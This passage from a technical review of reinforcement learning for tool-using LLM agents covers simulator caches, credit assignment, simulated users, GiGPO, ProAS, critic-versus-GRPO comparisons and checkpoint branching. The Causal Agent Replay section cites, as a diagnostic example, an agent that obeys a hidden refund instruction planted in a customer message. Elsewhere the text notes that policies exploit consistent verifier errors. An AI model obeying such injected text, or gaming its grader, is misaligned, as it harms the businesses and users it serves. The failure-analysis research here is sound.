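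To fix this, they give each task a cache that stores every tool call and its reply. When the agent makes a call equivalent to an earlier one, the simulator repeats the stored reply. After training, the caches held 30 entries on average, few enough to fit in the simulator's prompt.

In effect, every rollout that uses the cache runs in the same sampled version of the environment. In the two-token example, the gradient for the first token is +0.096 if the cache holds the good result and −0.024 if it holds the bad one. Their probability-weighted average is the correct 0.072, so a trainer who draws a new cache for each update keeps the right gradient on average. With one cache for the whole run, there is a 20% chance that training steadily pushes the model away from A on that task, even though A is the better choice. Averaging over many tasks that involve the same choice reduces the damage.

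A cache can also make the environment less realistic. It identifies a call only by the tool and its arguments, so checking a server's status after a restart returns the reply stored before it. If a call fails by chance, the cache returns the same failure on every retry, and the agent cannot learn that trying again often works. The cache also repeats wrong replies, which makes them easier for the policy to exploit, just as a consistent verifier error is easier to exploit than a random one.

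Lyu and colleagues say the cache made training much more stable, but they report no run without it. They did test the effect of hiding information from the agent. They moved details from the task instructions to a simulated user, so the agent had to ask for them. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 57.2% on the retail tasks of *τ²-Bench*, compared with 35.3% when the training instructions contained everything. Partial observability made training more useful here because the test tasks also require asking.

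Replies can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Liu and colleagues tested seven language models as simulators on 400 tool calls from 167 environments. Each model received the complete current state and the tool's source code, and had to predict both the reply and the new state. When a call changed nothing, the models got the state right at least 97% of the time. On calls that did change the state, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored as follows:

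| Changes to the state | Correct reply | Correct new state |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3–6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7–12 | 26% | 4% |

An agent could therefore receive a correct confirmation while the simulated database behind it is wrong. The test may exaggerate the problem, because it requires an exact match and some new values depend on the current time, which a simulator may not have access to. Whether the errors are systematic still matters for training, because random errors mostly add to the luck term, while systematic ones change which actions earn a reward.

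### Six problems for credit assignment

*From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's survey of credit assignment, lists six ways an environment can undermine a claim about which action deserves credit. The last column shows how many of 42 methods explicitly address each one.

| Problem | Why credit becomes uncertain | Minimum check | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition non-closure | The same text can accompany different underlying states | Restore the environment and any hidden execution state | 24 |
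| Partial observability | The log omits something that affects the outcome | Show that the log is sufficient, or inspect the hidden state | 10 |
| Limited replay | Nobody can repeat the situation exactly | Describe the replay method and measure its noise | 19 |
| Mixed action types | Tokens, tool calls and messages are not interchangeable | Test each type separately | 20 |
| Weak local verification | Nobody can check an intermediate step directly | Compare the judge's scores with real continuations | 32 |
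| Agent coupling | One agent's action changes what another does | Change messages or roles and measure the effect | 7 |

Two researchers independently classified the methods and agreed on 88.5% of the entries. The counts reflect what each method tries to address, not whether it succeeds.

The list has no separate entry for randomness. An unsaved file and an unpredictable user both count as transition non-closure, but they need different fixes. A snapshot can restore the file, whereas the trainer can only average over the user's possible responses.

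The survey's first identification result says when an experiment measures credit correctly. It defines the credit for an action $a$ as

$$\Delta=\mathbb E\big[R(\tau^{a})-R(\tau^{a'})\mid \text{same state before the action}\big],$$

where $a'$ comes from a stated set of alternatives. Both branches must also use the same later policy, time limit, scorer and rule for generating randomness. If the trainer restores the full state and runs both branches, the average difference is unbiased. Using the same random numbers in both branches can reduce the noise but doesn't change what the experiment measures. In plain text the saved tokens are enough to restore the state, apart from numerical noise. With tools, the trainer also needs the files, databases and sessions, and no snapshot can restore a human user's state of mind.

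The second result is that when logged actions depend on a hidden fact, the logs may not determine even the sign of an action's credit. Suppose a hidden fact $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the visible text is always the same, the logged action always equals $Z$, and every episode succeeds. In one possible world, action 1 always works but action 0 works only when $Z=0$, so action 1 is better by one half on average. In another, action 0 always works but action 1 works only when $Z=1$, so action 1 is worse by one half on average. Both worlds produce the same logs, so no analysis of the text, actions and scores can determine whether action 1 is better or worse.

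This result is less of a problem for training on a model's own rollouts than it seems. In the example, whoever chose the action must have known $Z$. If a model reads only the transcript, its action is independent of any hidden fact, given that transcript. Comparing average scores is then valid for any actions the model sometimes takes. The problem remains for logs of human experts who could see a screen that the log leaves out, or when software has deleted text the model used to choose its action.

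Even when credit is correct on average, it doesn't explain why a particular episode failed. Zhang distinguishes among poor decisions, missing information that the agent could not have obtained, and sensible attempts to find out more. A judge model that reads the finished transcript can easily confuse the three, because failure alone doesn't show whether the agent was unlucky.

### Training with unreliable users

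Simulated customers usually answer clearly and completely, which real ones often don't. To study the difference, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) has people and language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks from *τ-bench*. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, made the simulated customer less reliable instead. Their software replaced each sentence of the customer's finished reply with "[inaudible]" at a fixed probability. The customer's goals and knowledge stayed the same, and the customer didn't know what the agent had missed.

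Two Qwen3.5 models were trained with GRPO on *τ²-Bench* retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. The table shows the models' success with users who communicate clearly, then with users whose messages are missing 40% of their sentences.

| Model and test | Trained with clear users | Trained with 40% masking |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, *τ²-Bench* | 53.9%, then 41.2% | 47.1%, then 39.2% |
| 4B, ToolWOZ | 85.5%, then 74.6% | 85.9%, then 74.8% |
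| 2B, *τ²-Bench* | 40.2%, then 33.3% | 44.4%, then 38.9% |
| 2B, ToolWOZ | 74.9%, then 63.7% | 71.2%, then 62.1% |

Every policy did worse when sentences were missing, and training with missing sentences did not reliably help. Neither mixing the masking rates nor raising them gradually improved results by more than the noise. The noise is considerable, since three runs of one ToolWOZ configuration differed by up to 6.1 points.

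Prompting the agent to ask more questions increased its requests after a masked reply fivefold but barely changed its success rate. To find out why, Bao and colleagues restarted 150 conversations from points where masking seemed to have removed a necessary detail. Restoring the original reply raised success by 11 points. One request to repeat, at the right moment, recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that passed an audit. Asking after every masked sentence recovered only 12%. The agent mainly needs to recognise which missing detail matters, and a single score for the whole conversation gives it little information about that.

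Assigning credit to individual turns may help. With the 2-billion-parameter model on ToolWOZ and unreliable users, Bao and colleagues' turn-level method reached 76.8% and GRPO reached 72.0%. But that GRPO run also trained with 40% masking, and after a change in training settings it scored ten points higher than the one in the table. So for the smaller model, the settings mattered more than the type of user, and the evidence that training with unreliable users doesn't help is weaker than it looks in the table.

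The "[inaudible]" marker also makes the task easier in one respect, because it shows the agent that something is missing. If a customer forgets to mention a second booking, the agent gets no such sign.

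## Training over many turns

In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts through text commands, one episode can take 50 turns and more than 20,000 tokens, and the only score comes at the end. Researchers have tested many methods for long episodes on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The methods below are roughly in the order a developer might try them. The early ones need little more than a log, while branching needs snapshots of the environment.

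### One message as one action

The smallest change is to treat each complete message as an action. *Step-level MDP*, part of the documentation for the Agent-R1 training framework, defines the state as the prompt given to the model at each turn. The software can then produce the next state by appending each message and reply to the history, or by summarising, trimming or replacing the history. Training requires a log of the exact prompt at each call, because the probability of a message depends on that prompt.

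Grouping tokens into messages leaves the policy gradient unchanged, as it does within a single response. But it changes how the score propagates back when training uses a critic. A score 1,000 tokens away has almost no direct weight if $\lambda = 0.95$ applies at every token, but a score 20 turns away still has a weight of 0.36 if $\lambda$ applies once per turn.

A well-defined transition function is not enough to make this MDP valid, although the documentation says it is. If a summary drops a fact that affects later replies, two different situations can produce the same prompt. The policy gradient still works with the full episode score, but a critic gives both situations the same value, so using the change in its value between turns to assign credit can credit the wrong message.

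### A critic that averages over replies

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, split learning into two levels. Across turns, one language model learns $Q(s,a)$, the value of sending message $a$ in state $s$, and another learns $V(s)$, the average of $Q$ over the messages the current policy would write. For each stored turn with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the first model minimises

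$$\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma V(s')\big)^2.$$

Within a turn, the policy learns token by token with REINFORCE, using $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ as the score of the finished message. This lower level is ordinary text generation, so it needs no interaction with the environment.

The critic averages over random replies, because the average is the prediction that minimises squared error. In the earlier example with a tool, the state after message A is worth 0.6 with probability 0.8 and 0.1 with probability 0.2. Each rollout gets only one of these replies, but $Q$ settles at the average, 0.5. Old replies remain useful after the policy changes, since their probabilities depend on the tool and not on the model's weights. ArCHer therefore trains its critic on all previous interactions. This is no longer safe if the tool changes.

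Full transcripts almost never repeat, so in practice the critic has to average over similar situations, and how well it can do this is limited by how well the network generalises. Zhou and colleagues report that ArCHer needed about 100 times fewer samples than on-policy methods such as PPO. A later comparison is much less favourable to ArCHer. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to pursue a goal in conversation with a partner whose own goal was hidden. The table shows how far the model achieved its goal with three partner models.

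| Training | Qwen2.5-7B as partner | Qwen3-8B as partner | Qwen3.5-35B as partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 38.4% | 44.6% |
| ArCHer | 31.6% | 39.6% | 46.6% |
| Sotopia-RL, GRPO on single messages | 41.2% | 43.7% | 49.0% |
| SocialRL, PPO on whole conversations | 43.3% | 45.8% | 56.7% |

ArCHer was barely better than no training here. But SocialRL also scores every message on six criteria, such as progress towards the goal and care for the relationship, so the table doesn't show which critic is better.

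*SocialRL* also gives a reason to prefer a critic to a group baseline when replies are random. If $b_m$ is the group's baseline at turn $m$ and $U_m$ the gradient of the message's log-probability, the group baseline adds roughly

$$\sum_m \mathbb E\big[\|U_m\|^2\,(V(s_{m-1})-b_m)^2\big]$$

to the variance of the gradient. In the tool example, the group average of about 0.38 is too low by 0.22 after a good reply and too high by 0.28 after a bad one. A critic that has read the reply can correct for both, so past luck no longer affects the credit for later messages. The derivation assumes an accurate critic, and the results above don't test it, because SocialRL and Sotopia-RL also use different rewards.

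### Grouping steps by environment state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method for comparing individual steps without a critic. It relies on agents often returning to the same web page or room. Text prefixes can't recur within a response, and long prefixes seldom match across responses, but in ALFWorld more than 65% of environment states appeared more than once within a group of rollouts.

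GiGPO works as follows:

1. The agent attempts one task eight times from the same starting state.
2. The software groups all steps that begin in the same environment state, including repeat visits within one rollout.
3. Each step gets its discounted return, $R_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$, and its step advantage is that return minus the group's average. One version also divides by the standard deviation.
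4. The trainer adds the step advantage to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole episode.

Suppose that in one rollout the agent clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right item and buys it. In another, it clicks "next page" and fails. With $\gamma=0.95$, the returns for the three clicks on the results page are 0.86, 0.95 and 0. Subtracting their mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, gives step advantages of +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. Without the discount, the wrong and right clicks would have the same return. The discounted ranking is correct, but the wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it.

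The table shows success rates averaged over three runs. For GiGPO, it gives the version without division by the standard deviation.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| RLOO | 69.7% | 52.1% | 75.5% | 65.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |

These gains are large and take little compute. Grouping and scoring the steps took 0.54 seconds of a roughly six-minute update, or 0.15%. (Feng and colleagues state less than 0.002%, apparently because they confused a fraction with a percentage.) If no state recurs, the method reduces to GRPO.

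However, the results provide little evidence about random environments. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) models both ALFWorld and WebShop with deterministic transitions. In a random environment, each step's return would still depend partly on chance events in a single rollout.

GiGPO also needs a reliable way to recognise a state. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups observations only if their text is identical, which could fail on a page that displays the time. Observations with identical text can also have different histories. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) gives an ALFWorld example where the agent visits the same countertop twice with empty hands, but by the second visit it has already found and moved the target object.

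Comparing such visits between rollouts mainly adds noise, because the other rollout's return doesn't depend on the action under evaluation. Comparing them within one rollout can also introduce bias, because the earlier action affects the later return.

### Same state, different history

The visible history can affect an agent's success even when the environment is in the same state. In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 continuations from one point in an ALFWorld episode, then added four useless steps to the visible history and sampled 50 more. The success rate fell from 82% to 58%. This is a single episode, but the drop is nearly three standard errors.

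Useless steps are common in successful rollouts. In ALFWorld, 41.6% of the actions in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's successful GRPO rollouts were invalid or unproductive by ProAS's definition, and GRPO reinforced them along with the rest. ProAS builds a graph of transitions from earlier successes and removes positive credit from any action whose transition isn't in the graph. In failed rollouts, it shifts the penalty towards steps after which the model took many more steps without making progress. These changes raised GRPO's success rate by up to 16.7 points.

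ProAS depends on determinism more than GiGPO does because it scores an action partly by the state that followed. If a random timeout sends the agent to a state outside the graph, a sensible action loses its credit. The method also needs successful examples to start from.

### Random games and the echo trap

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen models on simple games, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross ice without falling into a hole. In Frozen Lake, a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways.

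| Game | Turns | Environment | Reward | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | One | Random | Payout of the chosen arm | PPO |
| Sokoban | Several | Deterministic | Small cost per action, bonuses for progress and completion | PPO |
| Frozen Lake | Several | Random | 1 for reaching the goal | GRPO |

They suggest that slipping makes values hard to estimate, and that the resulting bad critic destabilises PPO. The experiment gives only weak support for this. PPO did better on the bandit, which is also random, and Frozen Lake differs from Sokoban in its rewards as well as its randomness. The reported settings also include $\lambda=1$, where a bad critic makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them before clipping.

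In several runs, the agent improved with training and then got much worse, a pattern Wang and colleagues call the echo trap. Early in the bandit task, the model gave varied reasons for its choice, but by step 150 it was repeating nearly the same sentence. Repetition alone isn't a failure here, since the model had settled on the arm with the higher average payout, but other measures show the damage. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards within groups fell sharply at step 40. Average reward collapsed at step 90, when the gradient also spiked. *RAGEN-2* (2026) found that a failure it calls template collapse occurs reliably across training configurations.

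One remedy for collapse is to train only on the tasks whose rewards vary most between rollouts. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it during the run. In a deterministic game with a reliable score, different rewards from the same start must come from different choices, so this filter selects tasks with something to learn. On Frozen Lake's slippery ice, identical choices can also earn different rewards, so the filter may select tasks where luck matters most. The filter still helped there, but reward spread is a less reliable warning sign in random environments, because scores can keep varying by chance after a policy has become completely repetitive.

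### Comparing training with and without a critic

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering more than 1,200 training runs. It includes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that completes computer tasks by typing commands, with up to 64 turns per episode. PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 rollouts per update. With 2,048 rollouts, all methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

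Their explanation uses two properties of a gradient estimate. Its alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between its average direction and the true gradient. Its noise scale $\nu$ is its variance divided by the squared length of its average. With $B$ rollouts per update, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Larger batches reduce the noise but can't raise the cosine above $c$. For example, if PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$ while GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$, PPO is better below 1,500 rollouts and GRPO is better above that. This formula closely predicted the cosines measured in tests on a simulated running robot.

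The critic also saved compute when batches were small. PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute. However, each setting for the computer tasks had only one training run. The critic's input also included the grading tests and the desired final state, which many developers won't have in a usable form.

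Wei and colleagues also varied episode length on a single task, balancing a simulated pendulum. With 5-step episodes, GRPO needed only 4 rollouts per update to outperform the version of PPO that relied most on its critic. It needed 256 with 25-step episodes and 65,536 with 200-step episodes. This is good evidence that longer episodes make a critic more useful, but the experiment didn't vary how random the environment was.

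None of these comparisons isolates the effect of randomness. *RAGEN* changes the game along with the randomness, and the GiGPO results compare PPO and GRPO only in environments that Xi and colleagues treat as deterministic. In one of these, ALFWorld, PPO scored 18 points lower than GRPO with the smaller model and about 3 points higher with the larger one. A cleaner test would vary only the chance of slipping in Frozen Lake, keeping the maps, rewards and number of moves fixed.

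For now, batch size is a better guide than randomness for choosing between PPO and GRPO. *Turn-PPO* (2025), which treats each turn as one action, reports that PPO works better with more distinct tasks per batch, while GRPO benefits from more rollouts per task. It also recommends a higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy.

### Learning to predict the reply

The environment's replies can also serve as training data. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TAPO*, alternate normal reinforcement learning with updates that teach the same model to predict the next observation:

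$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\big[\log p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here $s_t$ is the current observation and $a_t$ is the agent's action. The data come from rollouts the trainer already has. Failed rollouts are as useful as successful ones, because a failed purchase still shows what each click does. Plain text generation has no environment reply to predict.

TAPO's separate loss is compatible with masking observation tokens in the policy gradient, because it makes the real reply more likely whatever the final score.

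| Model and method | WebShop, without TAPO | WebShop, with TAPO | ALFWorld, without TAPO | ALFWorld, with TAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 56.8% | 66.2% | 72.8% | 76.4% |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 67.4% | 71.7% | 86.7% | 88.4% |
| 7B, GRPO | 66.1% | 73.7% | 77.6% | 83.6% |
| 7B, GiGPO | 75.2% | 77.9% | 90.8% | 93.6% |

Success rose in every case, though several of the gains over GiGPO are within the reported variation between runs. Li and colleagues seem to have reused the figures without TAPO from Feng and colleagues, since the values and error ranges are identical, so small differences in setup may explain part of the gain.

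The improvement doesn't depend on randomness. The effect of a click in WebShop is predictable, but the model still has to learn it. If replies are random, the model can learn only their probabilities, and some of the training goes into unpredictable text, such as order numbers.

### Branching from a checkpoint

Branching gives more direct evidence about a single action, but when the model uses tools, the trainer has to restore the environment's full state. It can load a saved copy, called a checkpoint, or repeat the earlier actions, which works only if they produce the same replies.

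*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses branching to find out why an agent failed. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and the agent obeys. The refund call did the damage, but the agent decided to make it one step earlier. To find that step, Shah's software repeatedly keeps everything before step $k$, samples a new action from the same model and runs the episode to the end.

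The average score of those reruns is the value of the state before step $k$. It doesn't isolate the effect of that step, because each rerun also makes every later choice again. An irrelevant early step can seem important because the decisive choice comes after it. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step where choosing again still changes the outcome by more than the statistical error.

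*ProAS* has the same problem. In one failed episode, the researchers blocked the original action at four different points and sampled 50 continuations from each. The success rate was 24% from the point followed by the most steps without progress, then 16%, 10% and 0%. They conclude that actions followed by more wasted steps deserve larger penalties. But the number of wasted steps still to come can only stay the same or fall as the episode goes on, so the points with higher counts also came earlier. The agent may have recovered more often from those points because it had more chances left.

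If the tool is random, the point of commitment can also blame the model for bad luck. In the tool example, suppose the model sends A, gets the bad reply and fails. Three sets of reruns separate the causes:

| What stays fixed | What happens again | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before A | The message, the reply and all later steps | 0.38 |
| Everything up to and including A | The reply and all later steps | 0.50 |
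| Everything up to and including the bad reply | All later steps | 0.10 |

The message raised the chance of success by 0.12, and the reply then lowered it by 0.40. This drop is the luck term. With only a few reruns, 0.10 may be indistinguishable from zero, and applying the point-of-commitment rule would then single out A even though A was the better choice. Repeating the reply while keeping the message avoids this, but the trainer needs a checkpoint from just before the tool call.

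Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools that give reproducible replies and have no real side effects. With real tools, restoring a checkpoint on the developer's server would not reverse a refund that a bank has already paid.

### Sharing the same luck

A trainer can compare two actions under the same random events, a technique called common random numbers. Suppose a service is available half the time. Action $a$ succeeds whenever the service is available, and action $b$ succeeds in 80% of those cases, so their values are 0.5 and 0.4. If each action is run independently, the difference between their results has a variance of $0.25+0.24=0.49$. If the service's availability is the same in both runs, the variance can fall to 0.09, and the trainer needs about a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

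Using common random numbers gets harder as the branches diverge. If one branch makes an extra tool call, its third call may no longer correspond to the other branch's third call. Shah leaves the method for future work for this reason. A developer who controls the simulator could partly solve the problem by tying each random event to a particular service and time rather than to the call's position in the sequence.

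Common random numbers are a good choice for diagnosing an agent, but their benefit for training is less certain. When *Luck Is Not Skill* gave all rollouts in a group the same tool faults or grader noise, the measured gradient noise fell at the sampled checkpoints. But the paper also constructs a case where sharing makes the gradient noisier, and neither of its preregistered main tests of learning succeeded.

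### Measuring how much luck matters

Before choosing a method, a developer can measure how much luck affects the score. The earlier replay test checks whether replies change, and this experiment shows whether those changes affect the score.

1. Choose ten tasks that the agent sometimes solves, and save the actions from four rollouts of each.
2. Reset the environment to the same starting state and send the saved actions again, without calling the model. Do this 20 times for each rollout.
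3. Record the first reply that differs from the original and the final score of each replay. Leave out the original score, since the agent chose those actions in response to the original replies.

If action sequence $i$ succeeds in a fraction $q_i$ of its replays, and $\bar q$ is the average for that task, the share of the variance due to luck is roughly

$$\frac{\text{average of } q_i(1-q_i)}{\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}.$$

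For example, if half the sequences succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, luck accounts for $0.09/0.25=36\%$ of the variance in outcomes. The combined figure for all tasks is the sum of the numerators divided by the sum of the denominators. The 800 replays need no text generation, so most of the work is running the environment.

Fixed actions don't change when the situation does, so this share may overstate the effect of luck on an agent that would retry after a timeout. A second round can correct for this by letting the model choose the actions as soon as a reply differs.

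| Result | What to try |
|---|---|
| Same replies and same scores | RLOO or GRPO, plus GiGPO if states recur. Repeating the saved actions can replace checkpoints for branching. |
| Different replies but same scores | The same training methods, with states matched by their important contents instead of exact text. Branching needs checkpoints. |
| Different scores, and the developer controls the random events | GRPO with large batches or a turn-level critic with small ones. Common random numbers help when comparing individual actions. |
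| Different scores, and the developer can only restart the task | The same choice by batch size, with separate critic predictions before and after each reply. |
| No way to restart the task | A turn-level critic trained on stored interactions. The replay experiment isn't possible. |

TAPO is an option in every row, as long as the replies contain something predictable.

The experiment is worth repeating during training because, as the agent improves, its rollouts become more alike and luck accounts for a larger share of the remaining variance.
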